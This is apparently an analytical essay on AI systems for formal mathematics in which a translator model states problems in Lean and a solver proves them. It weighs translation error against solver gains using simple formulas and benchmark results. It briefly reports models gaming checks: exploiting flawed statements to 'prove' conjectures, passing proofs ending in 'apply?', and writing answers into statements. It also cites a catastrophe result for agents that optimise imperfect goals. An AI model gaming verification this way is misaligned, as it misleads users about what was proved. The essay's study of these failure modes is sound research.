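Writing even a short statement can require an expert. When Loeffler first announced a Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis, it lacked the condition that s is not 1. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean users usually assign an arbitrary value where a function is undefined. In this case, though, the value followed from earlier choices in the construction. If it had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false, since the real part of 1 is not 1/2. The mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the omission. After a long calculation, Loeffler and Stoll established that the value is about −0.98, so the original version was sound. They warn that an AI could exploit such an oversight to "prove" or "disprove" a conjecture without addressing the real question.

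Copying a good statement can also introduce errors. The extended Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about a larger family, the Dedekind zeta functions. A translator might copy Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis and substitute the library's Dedekind zeta function. The result would compile but be provably false, because the library's function returns 0 wherever its defining sum does not converge, which creates zeros that the real function doesn't have. Google DeepMind deliberately leaves this conjecture out until Mathlib has a proper definition. So the translator can be far weaker than a solver that proves the Riemann hypothesis, but it still needs some knowledge of number theory and a good deal of knowledge about the library.

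These results came from general models, which are not human-blind, and some of the models had expert help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's letter about the discovery. By his account, he chose to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and steered Claude to the right counterpart in the real one, and Claude then went well beyond what he had expected. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts these months of guided work with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's results.

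Alpöge's guidance concerned the method, since the statement was already settled. In a split system, the translator would have to formalize such advice as well as the statement. A mathematician could ask for a particular intermediate result, but "look for something like this simpler case" is much harder to write in Lean. The algorithm for 3-SAT and OpenAI's single-prompt results suggest that many problems don't need such hints, at least when the solver has learned from the mathematical literature. How much a human-blind solver would lose without that literature is unknown, so the results are good evidence about the length of statements but weak evidence about the split design.

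The choice of examples also favours the optimistic view. A conjecture becomes famous partly because people can state it briefly and agree on what it means. Mathematicians had spent decades, and for the Riemann hypothesis more than a century, making these questions exact before any AI saw them. The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems that people translated by hand for a formal solver are similarly favourable examples, because contest authors write problems to be short and unambiguous. In the Arbital dialogue, Bob complains that his young field has almost no questions stated this precisely. Transit planners are in much the same position, because no library contains a vetted definition of what passengers want from a bus network.

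## A model that separates a ceiling from diminishing returns

The pessimists argue mostly from wishes that nobody can state exactly, and the optimists from problems that fit on one line. To compare the two cases, it helps to reduce a split system to three quantities. Let t be the chance that the translator's statement is faithful, s the chance that the solver succeeds on it, and V the value of a solved task to the person who asked. If a failed or mistranslated request is worth nothing, the average request is worth

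usefulness = V · t · s

Suppose V is $100 and t is 0.7. Raising s from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts usefulness from $35 to $42 per request, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 also adds $7. As in the earlier example of 100 requests, a weak translator alone reduces the value of each gain in s by the same proportion and caps usefulness, here at V · t, or $70.

The quantity s measures the solver's results but not the computing power they require. If each tenfold increase in computing power halves the solver's failures, s rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.875, so each increase brings half as much as the one before. This would happen even with a perfect translator. The translator's effect can be isolated by dividing the gain from a better solver by the gain the same solver would bring with perfectly translated statements. If this ratio stays at 0.7, the translator only reduces every gain by the same 30%. If the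 ratio falls as solvers improve, the translator is causing diminishing returns.

The formula also shows that a better translator is worth most to developers who already have a strong solver. Raising t from 0.7 to 0.8 adds $2 per request when s is 0.2, but $9 when s is 0.9.

All this assumes that t is the same for every task, that wrong answers do no damage, that translation takes no time, and that V never changes. Dropping any one of these assumptions changes the result.

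### Harder tasks that are harder to state

Suppose 100 requests fall into four difficulty bands of 25 each, and each upgrade lets the solver handle every request in one more band. The translator does worse in each successive band.

| Band | t | Correct answers the upgrade adds | With perfect translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 15 | 25 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 7.5 | 25 |
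| Hardest | 0.1 | 2.5 | 25 |

The translator now causes diminishing returns, and the ceiling is 47.5 correct answers. A developer who knew only the average value of t, 0.475, would expect about 12 more correct answers from each upgrade. That estimate is far too low for the first upgrade and far too high for the last.

One reason t could fall this way is that harder tasks may need longer statements. Suppose a translator gets each clause of a specification right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that the whole statement is faithful is then 0.99 raised to the number of clauses, which is about 0.9 for 10 clauses, 0.6 for 50, 0.3 for 120 and 0.1 for 230, the same values as in the table. The lowest value is realistic for some research. *FormalTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science,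 and the best model scored only 11.2% for statements provably equivalent to the experts' versions.

But a task can be hard to solve and still be easy to state. The Riemann hypothesis is in the top band for solving difficulty, yet it can be stated in fewer than 100 characters of Lean. In a field where the hardest problems had the simplest statements, the trend in the table would reverse, and each upgrade would add more than the last. Two translators with the same average t can therefore have opposite effects on returns.

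### When a wrong answer does damage

An engineer who relies on a proof of the wrong safety property may end up worse off than with no proof. Call the cost of a solved but unfaithful statement c, and assume for now that the solver succeeds on unfaithful statements as often as on faithful ones. Then

usefulness = s · (V · t − c · (1 − t))

The part in brackets is negative whenever t is below c/(V + c), which is 0.75 when V is $100 and c is $300. If t is 0.7, each solved statement yields an average gain of $70 and an average loss of $90, for a net loss of $20. Improving the solver from a 50% success rate to a perfect one then doubles the average loss per request from $10 to $20. If t rises to 0.8, a perfect solver produces an average gain of $20 per request.

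*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for grading language models. It recommends telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, then giving one point for a correct answer and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. In a split system with t at 0.9 and V at $100, the user breaks even if a wrong answer costs $900.

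Users can also refuse to act on an answer. Suppose a reviewer compares each statement with the request, catches 80% of the unfaithful ones and never rejects a faithful one. Out of 100 solved statements with t at 0.7, 70 faithful and 6 unfaithful remain. The faithful ones bring in $7,000 and the unfaithful ones cost $1,800, for a gain of $5,200 before the reviewer's pay. Without the reviewer, the same 100 statements lose $2,000.

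The assumption that the solver succeeds equally often on faithful and unfaithful statements matters a good deal. An unfaithful statement that can't be proved wastes the solver's time but gives nobody a false result. If the statement is trivial, such as a theorem whose goal is "True", a weak solver can already prove it and mislead the user, so a stronger solver adds no false results of this kind. A stronger solver does more harm only when unfaithful statements are difficult but still provable.

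The cost c may also rise with the solver's power. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses an AI agent that maximises an imperfect description of what people want, and measures the description in bits, as Shah did. Unless the number of bits is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe. Under certain conditions, though, for any number of bits there is a description that lets a sufficiently limited agent do better than the status quo. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. Usefulness can therefore rise with ability up to a point and then collapse. The result is about agents that act in the world, but a solver that only returns proofs has far fewer ways to do harm.

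### Amdahl's law

Even a perfect translator takes time. Amdahl (1967) described a similar limit on computers with many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary use were housekeeping that had to run one after another. Amdahl calculated that even if a specialised machine halved that share, the housekeeping would limit the total gain to between five and seven times. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was "wasted" unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much.

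In its modern form, Amdahl's law covers any process in which one part speeds up and another doesn't. If the unchanged part takes a share f of the original time and the rest becomes k times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

If a request needs two hours of translation and eight hours of solving, f is 0.2. A solver ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 hours to 2.8, a 3.6-fold speed-up. A solver 100 times as fast cuts it to 2.08 hours, a 4.8-fold speed-up. Even an instant solver would leave the two hours of translation, so the speed-up can't exceed fivefold. Going from 10 to 100 times as fast saves 43 minutes, and any further improvement in the solver can save less than five minutes more. The system therefore has both a ceiling and diminishing returns, even though every statement is faithful.

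The law is less restrictive for a company that handles many requests. Amdahl's housekeeping steps had to run one after another, but separate requests can go to separate translators. Five translators can prepare five times as many statements as one, at about five times the cost. The limit of five then applies to how much faster one person gets an answer, and the company can increase its total output by paying for more translation.

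People also tend to give faster machines bigger problems. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. The sequential share of the work was 0.4% to 0.8%, which by Amdahl's formula would limit the speed-up to about 110 to 200 times. Gustafson explained that researchers use a more powerful computer to run a more detailed simulation in the same time, and the sequential part hardly grows.

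A mathematician with a solver 100 times as fast could do the same. In two hours, they might now state a problem that would have taken the old solver 800 hours. By Gustafson's measure, the system does 0.2 + 0.8 · 100, or about 80, times as much work in the same ten hours. Whether that work is worth 80 times as much depends on the problem.

### When stronger solvers reach more valuable tasks

Suppose t stays at 0.7 and s at 0.9, but each generation of solvers can take on tasks worth ten times as much as the previous generation could. With V at $100, $1,000 and $10,000, usefulness is $63, $630 and $6,300 per request. The translator mistranslates 30% of requests, so the end-to-end success rate can't exceed 70%, but usefulness in dollars has no ceiling as long as more valuable tasks remain.

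Small gains in reliability can open up much longer tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider an AI that gets each step of a task right with probability p and fails if it makes a single mistake. It has an even chance of finishing a task of about

steps = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With p at 0.99, that is 69 steps. At 0.999 it is 693, and at 0.9999 about 6,930. The second improvement in p is a tenth the size of the first, yet each makes the feasible task ten times as long. If the value of a task follows its length, a benchmark of single steps would show diminishing returns while V was growing rapidly.

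The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the AI never corrects them. Sinha and colleagues tested language models on the simple task of keeping a running total of numbers they looked up in a list. Accuracy per step fell as the models saw more of their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

A longer solution helps only if the statement stays short. The earlier translator gets 99% of clauses right. If each clause adds $1 to the value of a task, a perfect solver paired with that translator is worth an average of $9 on a task with 10 clauses, $37 on one with 100 and $23 on one with 230. The average peaks at about 100 clauses, so a solver that can handle 230 is no more useful than one that can handle only 100. Halving the translator's error rate would double the peak average and move the peak to about 200 clauses.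 Without a better translator, the average would keep rising only if the value of a task grew by more than 1% with every added clause.

For returns not to diminish across the four bands, task value must also rise enough from each band to the next to offset the fall in t. Moderate tasks would have to be worth at least 1.5 times as much as easy ones, hard tasks at least twice as much as moderate ones, and the hardest at least three times as much as hard ones.

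### O-rings and weak links

Economists have studied the same problem in factories and whole economies. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes production in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's model, a worker's skill is the expected share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. Output is proportional to all these shares multiplied together, so V · t · s is Kremer's formula with two tasks.

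Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, as two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. If the quality of work halves in each of two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75%. The reward for skill in every other task also falls by 75%, so those workers have less reason to improve. Firms with skilled workers in most positions therefore bid the most for a skilled worker in the last one. By the same logic, halving t halves what a developer can gain by improving the solver.

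In one variant, production happens in stages and workers can spot a defective item before doing more work on it. The best workers then go to the last stage, where a mistake destroys the most valuable input. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who left canvases and most of a figure to assistants and painted the faces and hands himself. This seems to favour a weaker translator followed by a stronger solver, but only if someone checks that the translation is faithful before the solver starts.

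Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, developed a related idea in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, where a problem at any point in a production chain can reduce output substantially. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tasks are weak links if their elasticity of substitution is less than one. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When it is below one, even an infinite amount of every task except one leaves total output finite. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs are translation T and solving S, their formula becomes

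output = 1 / (1/T + 1/S)

With T and S both at 10, output is 5. Raising S to 100 gives 9.1, raising it to 1,000 gives 9.9, and no value of S gives more than 10. This is a form of Amdahl's law, because the time a request takes is the translation time plus the solving time. Jones and Tonetti trace their weak links partly to Kremer, but Kremer's product has constant returns to each worker's skill until that skill reaches 1, the maximum for a probability, whereas the formula with a low elasticity has diminishing returns from the start.

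The history of computing fits the second pattern. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices very fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income that goes to computers rose to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. They also estimate that 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over new tasks. For a split system, this suggests that extending the solver to new kinds of request may matter more than improving it on the old ones, and each new kind of request needs translation.

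Sources disagree about how much weak links limit growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, but GDP rises by only 19%. That figure assumes an elasticity of 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, GDP would double. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to differing views of these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to arrive earlier. Even in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines take over the last weak links.

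A stronger solver can also lead to better translations. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb analyse a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others. An expert who no longer writes proofs could spend those hours checking statements. If this raised t from 0.7 to 0.9, with V at $100 and s at 0.9, usefulness would rise from $63 to $81, even though the translator's ability had not changed.

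### Four things to measure

The two sides agree on most of this arithmetic. They differ over the values that go into it, and researchers can measure those.

1. **How do returns behave while t stays fixed?** Researchers can give a series of stronger solvers the same machine-written statements, and then expert-written statements of the same problems. The ratio between the two gains shows whether the translator is a discount or a growing bottleneck. It also matters how many proofs are of the wrong statement, so Ospanov and colleagues score their pipeline twice, with and without credit for proofs of oversimplified problems.
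2. **Can solvers repair statements?** The formulas treat t as independent of the solver. If the solver repairs half of the translator's unfaithful statements, t rises from 0.7 to 0.85. Kremer mentions the similar case of a pilot with a backup, where it is best to pair the most skilled worker with the least skilled. A strong solver could then make a good translator less necessary.
3. **How does t vary by field?** The average is not enough, because returns depend on whether t falls as tasks become harder and more valuable. The cost of a wrong answer matters too, since a value of t that is good enough for exploring conjectures may be dangerous for a braking system.
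4. **What do rivals offer?** A user with a $100 task will accept a split system that is worth $63 per request if the alternative is worth $40. If a general agent, a single model that both interprets and solves requests, is worth $80 at the same price, the user has a reason to switch even if the split system is still far below its ceiling.

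## What experiments show when the solver improves and the translator does not

The most direct way to test whether a weak translator limits a strong solver is to keep the translator fixed and swap in better solvers. Two studies from 2025 did this with several translators. A third, from August 2026, tested recent models separately at stating theorems and at proving them. The 2025 studies used small models that are much weaker than current ones, so their scores are out of date, but the change in scores from one solver to the next is still relevant.

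### Two translators and five solvers

Ospanov and colleagues tested every combination of two translators and five solvers on the competition problems in miniF2F. The translators, Herald and Kimina, are language models trained to translate mathematics into Lean. For each problem, a translator wrote up to 128 candidate statements, and human experts kept the first one that compiled and was faithful to the problem. Each solver then had 32 attempts at a proof. In the strict "Olympiad setting", proving an excessively simplified version of a problem earned no credit.

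The team used both the original benchmark and a corrected version, in which they changed more than 300 Lean statements and rewrote the English to match. The table shows the percentage of the 244 test problems solved, with the weakest solver on the left. In the last row, the solvers worked from the corrected, human-written statements.

| Benchmark | Statements by | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Goedel-Prover | Kimina-Prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Goedel-Prover-V2 |
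|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Herald | 21.7 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 33.2 | 36.9 |
| Original | Kimina | 24.2 | 27.9 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 49.2 |
| Corrected | Herald | 31.1 | 34.8 | 38.9 | 44.7 | 50.0 |
| Corrected | Kimina | 41.8 | 47.5 | 58.6 | 60.2 | 69.7 |
| Corrected | People | 41.0 | 48.4 | 59.0 | 68.1 | 74.2 |

Each solver upgrade increased the number of problems solved with either translator, and the gains did not steadily shrink. On the corrected benchmark, with Herald as the translator, the first upgrade raised the share of problems solved by 3.7 percentage points and the last raised it by 5.3.

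Correcting the benchmark also raised the score with Kimina and the strongest solver from 49.2% to 69.7%, although neither model had changed. Some of what looked like poor translation therefore came from questions that lacked a condition or gave a wrong answer.

The last row makes it possible to separate the translator's effect from the solver's. The team also ran the experiment on the 244 problems in MiniF2F's validation set. Across all 488 corrected problems, replacing the weakest solver with the strongest added 27.9 points on statements written by people and 25.0 points on Kimina's, which is 90% as much. Experts who reviewed Kimina's translations accepted 90% of them as faithful. A constant discount predicts this match, but its closeness is partly luck, since the ratio of the two gains was 84% on the test problems and 98% on the validation problems.

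A third version of the benchmark stays closer to the real competitions. Multiple-choice problems keep all their options, and where a contest asks for a number, the solver has to find it before proving that it is right. These problems are harder to state formally. Experts accepted only 76% of Kimina's translations, and the gain from the better solver on those translations fell to 75% of its gain on statements written by people. With Herald, the weaker translator, the ratio was 62% on the corrected version and 49% on the competition version. In one case, a general model, OpenAI's o4-mini, worked out the answer while translating and wrote it into the statement, which made the proof much easier but earned no credit under the scoring.

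With Kimina's statements, the ratio fell as solvers improved, which suggests a growing bottleneck. On the corrected problems, the first two solver upgrades together produced 97% of the gain they produced on human-written statements, and the last two produced 80%. With Herald's statements, the ratio rose from 48% to 80%. Neither trend is strong evidence, because one problem is worth 0.2 points on the full set and the five solvers come from different laboratories.

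The experts' help also makes both translators look better than they would for an ordinary user, who has nobody to read through 128 Lean statements and pick a faithful one. The rows for Herald and Kimina show how well a translator does with a skilled human reviewer.

### How automatic judges inflate the scores

Developers who cannot afford such reviewers usually ask a language model whether a statement is faithful. Herald's developers used two models: one translated the Lean statement back into English, and the other compared the result with the original problem. When Ospanov and colleagues repeated this procedure on the original test problems, the automatic judge passed 97.5% of Herald's output, while Lean experts passed 62.7%. For Kimina, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

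The two percentages measure slightly different things because the experts looked only at the first candidate that compiled, whereas the judge could choose among all 128. This also gave the judge 128 chances to make a mistake. If every candidate for a problem is wrong and the judge mistakenly passes 3% of wrong statements, independently each time, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.97^128, or about 98%. With a single candidate per problem, the judge was stricter than the experts, passing 58.6% of Kimina's statements while they passed 88.1%.

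Such inflated scores made complete systems look much better than they were. Earlier papers had reported 97% for translation and 69% for solving, so by the formula V · t · s, a combined system should solve about 67% of the problems. Ospanov and colleagues measured about 36% on the original benchmark. If translation was really 66% accurate, as they estimate for Herald, the predicted rate drops to 46%, and errors in the benchmark explain much of the remaining difference.

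### A harder exam

Yu and colleagues tested their *Mathesis* system on miniF2F and on a harder set of 488 proof problems from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. The Gaokao set includes problem types that other benchmarks leave out as difficult to formalize, such as geometry and problems that introduce new definitions. One problem defines an "(i, j)-separable sequence" in a long sentence and asks for a proof about it, so the translator has to build the definition in Lean before it can state the goal.

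The table gives the percentage of problems solved with Goedel-Prover and with a stronger solver. "Mathesis" in the first column is the best of the team's own translators.

| Statements by | MiniF2F, upgrade to Mathesis-Prover | MiniF2F, upgrade to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Gaokao, upgrade to Mathesis-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 26.6 → 34.8 | 26.6 → 42.2 | 5.7 → 7.2 |
| Kimina | 49.6 → 59.4 | 49.6 → 59.4 | 8.8 → 11.7 |
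| Mathesis | 52.8 → 64.3 | 52.8 → 63.9 | 11.6 → 18.0 |
| People | 57.6 → 69.2 | 57.6 → 68.0 | 10.0 → 13.7 |

On the Gaokao problems, the better solver raised the score by 1.5 points (26%) with Herald and by 6.4 points (55%) with Mathesis, the best translator. Under a constant discount, the two percentages would be equal. Herald's statements seem to have kept the stronger solver from using its extra ability, as the pessimists would expect.

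The pattern does not hold on miniF2F, where stronger provers helped Herald, the worst translator, more than they helped better ones. Upgrading to Mathesis-Prover raised Herald's score by 31% and Mathesis's by 22%. Upgrading to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 added 15.6 points with Herald and 11.1 with the best translator. The Gaokao result also rests on few problems, since 1.5 points is about seven of them.

The version Yu and colleagues published in 2026 has 495 Gaokao problems and revised results. Replacing Goedel-Prover with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 raised the number of problems solved by 55% with Herald as the translator and by 95% with Kimina. Their other reported percentages imply an increase of about 85% with the best translator. According to their conference slides, the stronger solver scored 11% with Herald, 17% with Kimina and 25% with the best translator. So a very poor translator limited the gain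 from upgrading the solver, but a translator better than Kimina did not increase the proportional gain further.

Yu and colleagues conclude that improving the translator often helps more than improving the solver, though this depends on the starting point. Replacing Herald with their best translator raised scores on the Gaokao problems by 86% to 122%, more than the solver upgrade did. But a developer who already had Kimina and Goedel-Prover would have gained 49% from the better translator and 95% from the better solver.

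### When machine statements outscore human ones

In the first version of the study, Mathesis-Prover solved 18.0% of the Gaokao problems from the machine's statements but only 13.7% from statements that people had written and checked. There is no obvious reason for a faithful machine translation to make the same problem easier, so readers should be cautious about the study's other results.

Yu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, a harmless one, is that people stated every condition precisely, including the domain of each function or sequence, and the solvers had seen little Lean in that style during training. The ranking of the solvers supports this. Mathesis-Prover beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on the machine's statements, 18.0% to 16.8%, but lost to it on the human ones, 13.7% to 15.2%.

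The other explanation is that some of the machine's statements were unfaithful and easier to prove. No person checked them in this experiment. An automatic scorer chose which ones to send to the solver, and in a separate test against human labels, 94% of the statements it passed were correct. It passed at least one statement for 71% of the Gaokao problems. If 6% of those were wrong, the solver received an unfaithful statement for about 4% of all problems, which is about the size of the gap between 13.7% and 18.0%. These errors could explain the whole gap only if the solver proved nearly all of the wrong statements, which is unlikely. But the team had trained the translator partly on which statements a solver could prove, which could have favoured easy ones.

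Some of the solvers' proofs also passed the check without a real argument by ending in "apply?", a Lean command that searches for a useful theorem. Yu and colleagues removed these proofs from the results.

### Stating and proving research theorems

*FormalTCS*, by Wang and colleagues, uses research results rather than exam problems: 143 theorems from papers accepted at leading theoretical computer science conferences in 2025 and 2026. Experts wrote each theorem in English and in Lean and checked a complete formal proof, which averaged nearly 1,900 lines. The models then had eight attempts to translate each English theorem into Lean and, as a separate task, eight attempts to prove the experts' Lean statement.

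| Model | Stating the theorem (%) | Proving the experts' statement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (small) | 2.8 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (medium) | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (large) | 10.5 | 26.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (medium) | 9.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 (large) | 11.2 | 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash (small) | 7.0 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro (large) | 8.4 | 21.0 |

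Claude Opus 5 proved 41 of the experts' statements but wrote an acceptable statement for only 16 theorems. If these scores are accurate, even a perfect solver that relied on Opus 5 as its translator could answer at most those 16 requests. The models did much better when they wrote proofs in English. Opus 5 scored 68.7 out of 100, although another language model did the grading.

Larger models were better at both stating and proving theorems, and stating improved proportionally more. From the smallest to the largest GPT-5.6 model, the score for stating rose almost fourfold and the score for proving a little less than twofold. A developer who moves to a larger general model therefore gets a better translator as well as a better solver, whereas upgrading a human-blind solver would not improve the translator.

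The low scores for stating theorems are partly due to the test. Wang and colleagues used BEq+, which accepts a model's statement only if an automatic search finds Lean proofs that the statement and the experts' version imply each other. A pass is good evidence that the two mean the same, but a failure may only mean that the search missed a proof. The models had to choose their own definitions, and two faithful definitions can look very different. One person might define a network as a list of connected pairs and another as a table of zeros and ones, and proving that theorems about the two are equivalent can be difficult.

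Researchers also cannot simply use a stronger solver to search for proofs that two statements are equivalent. Any two theorems imply each other, because each can be proved without using the other. A very strong solver could therefore prove that two unrelated theorems are equivalent, so a useful test has to limit the search or check that each proof uses the statement it starts from.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) applied BEq, a related version of this test, to 183 pairs of Lean statements. Both statements in each pair translated the same textbook sentence and had passed the paper's other checks. BEq confirmed only 62% of the pairs as equivalent, and only 49% when the two statements were written differently, which suggests that this type of test misses many faithful translations. If BEq+ also missed half of the faithful statements in *FormalTCS*, Opus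 5's true translation score would be about 23%, still below its 28.7% for proving. Research definitions are harder to match than textbook ones, so the share missed could be larger.

The way Wang and colleagues built the benchmark supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the formal statements with access to the source paper, and experts had to make substantive corrections to 31% of them. The other 69% needed none, although the same model scored only 10.5% on the test. Access to the paper and to an expert-checked proof plan explains some of the difference, but probably not all. The experts corrected only 15% of the formal proofs, about half the rate for statements, because Lean had already rejected the faulty ones.

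Wang and colleagues also had three copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, instead of people, propose new theorems, state them in Lean and filter out the dull ones. Of the 64 claims that remained, 6 survived expert review and proof checking. Most of the others were already known or unimportant. The models proved a much higher share of the expert-approved claims than of the benchmark theorems. The process lacked good questions, which was Bob's complaint in the Arbital dialogue, and neither a better translator nor a better solver would have fixed that.

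### Newer translators

Translation has improved quickly since the 2025 studies. Zhang and colleagues asked models to formally state 227 results from university textbooks in algebra, analysis and topology. They accepted a statement if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Three specialised translators, including Herald and Kimina, had only 10% to 14% of their statements accepted. Experts had accepted 90% of Kimina's statements of contest problems, so a translator that limits a solver only slightly in one area can be nearly useless in another.

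GPT-5.2, a general model, scored 21% on a single attempt. The later models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 83% when GPT-5.2 was the only judge. Both may have seen the textbooks in training, since the text is public. Even so, a perfect solver could answer several times as large a share of requests with these models as with the specialised translators of 2025.

The real scores of the two newest models may be higher still, because the judge, GPT-5.2, was by then weaker than the models it was judging. Claude Opus 5.5 and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 compiling statements that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and they found only 4 real translation errors. Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, but in an earlier trial the same procedure had agreed with human reviewers at least as well as the humans agreed with one another. GPT-5.2 had also given one statement 10 points and a nearly identical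 one 2. Even a fairly accurate judge will be wrong in most of its rejections if the translator makes very few errors. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good statements and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. Then 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translator's statements are bad, but only 8% are correct when 1% are bad. The automatic scores of 2025 were often too generous, but a similar judge can be too harsh on a much better translator.

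Human reviewers can also miss translation errors. One textbook exercise involves the claim that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. GPT-5.2, working with search tools and compiler feedback, wrote a Lean version that looks right. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets all the conditions without containing the identity. One automatic judge and one of the three human reviewers gave this false statement full marks.

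Even with the newest models, compilation alone is a poor guide to whether a translation is faithful. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, asked to translate a correct written proof, produced a completely different Lean proof that compiled. In another example, the written proof wrongly factorises x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the Lean translation replaces the argument with a correct one. This would mislead a mathematician who wanted to check the original proof. It matters less in a split system, where the solver can find its own proof as long as the statement is translated correctly.

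### Discount, diminishing returns or ceiling

None of these experiments shows a solver proving every faithfully translated statement. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It split 184 undergraduate proofs into about 1,700 steps and had one model state each step in Lean and another prove it. With the weaker pair of models, 46.5% of the steps failed at translation and 19.6% at proving. With a stronger pair, the figures were 38.9% and 5.6%. The system then completed 53% of the steps, and a perfect solver could have raised this to only about 59%, so nearly all further progress had to come from translation. Both models changed at once and an automatic scorer judged the translations, so the comparison is not a controlled test.

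The constant discount is the best supported of the three meanings of "cap". On the miniF2F problems, Kimina reduced the gains from better solvers by about the fraction of problems it mistranslated, and the last solver upgrades were still worthwhile. The evidence for diminishing returns is mixed because Herald held back the better solver on the Gaokao problems but not on miniF2F. A fixed translator always implies some ceiling, whose level depends heavily on the field. The ceiling was about 90% for Kimina on the corrected contest problems, and for research theorems it may be below the solver's present ability.

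## Whether a stronger solver can repair a poor translation

In those experiments, the solvers only tried to prove what the translators had written. A solver can also test a statement, for instance by trying to refute it, and the translator can try again whenever the solver catches a bad one. If this works often enough, a stronger solver can make up for part of a translator's weakness.

### Two wrong translations of one problem

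The sequence problem from Yu and colleagues, which Kimina mistranslated in two different ways, makes a good test. It concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Sₙ is the sum of the first n terms, and for every n

2Sₙ/n + n = 2aₙ + 1

The task is to prove that the sequence is arithmetic. Setting n = 2 gives a₁ + a₂ + 2 = 2a₂ + 1, so a₂ is 1 more than a₁, and every later term is also 1 more than the one before it.

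One translation, the circular version, lists the conclusion among its hypotheses. The other, the shifted version, adds up the wrong terms. Lean usually counts from 0, and the translator wrote a sum from a₀ to aₙ₋₁ where the problem has a₁ to aₙ. The equation then gives a₂ − a₁ = 1/2 and a₃ − a₂ = 2/3, so the sequence isn't arithmetic and the statement is false.

### Proving the negation

The simplest method gives the solver each statement together with its negation, the claim that the statement is false. If the solver proves the negation, the system discards the statement and moves on to the translator's next attempt. This catches the shifted version, because the solver only has to find one sequence that meets the conditions without being arithmetic, such as the one that begins 0, 0, 1/2, 7/6. The circular version passes because it is true, so its negation has no proof.

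A solver can also look for a contradiction among the hypotheses. The circular version happens to contain one, because its sum also starts at a₀, which makes the equation rule out arithmetic sequences. If the translator had written the sum correctly, the hypotheses would be consistent, so this check would find nothing. The obvious proof of the circular version never uses the equation, which is a better warning sign because people rarely state a condition for no reason.

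Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), a different group from the *Mathesis* team, used negation to help filter translations for *FormalMATH*, a collection of 5,560 problems in Lean. Several language models first compared each compiling translation with the original, and only translations that all of them accepted were kept. Provers such as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 then tried to refute the remaining statements, which removed only 1.6% of them. Twelve Olympiad medallists read the rest and kept 72.09%, so about 28% of the statements that had passed every automatic check were unacceptable. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 was the weakest of the five solvers that Ospanov and colleagues compared, and a current solver would probably refute more, but no solver can refute an unfaithful statement that is true.

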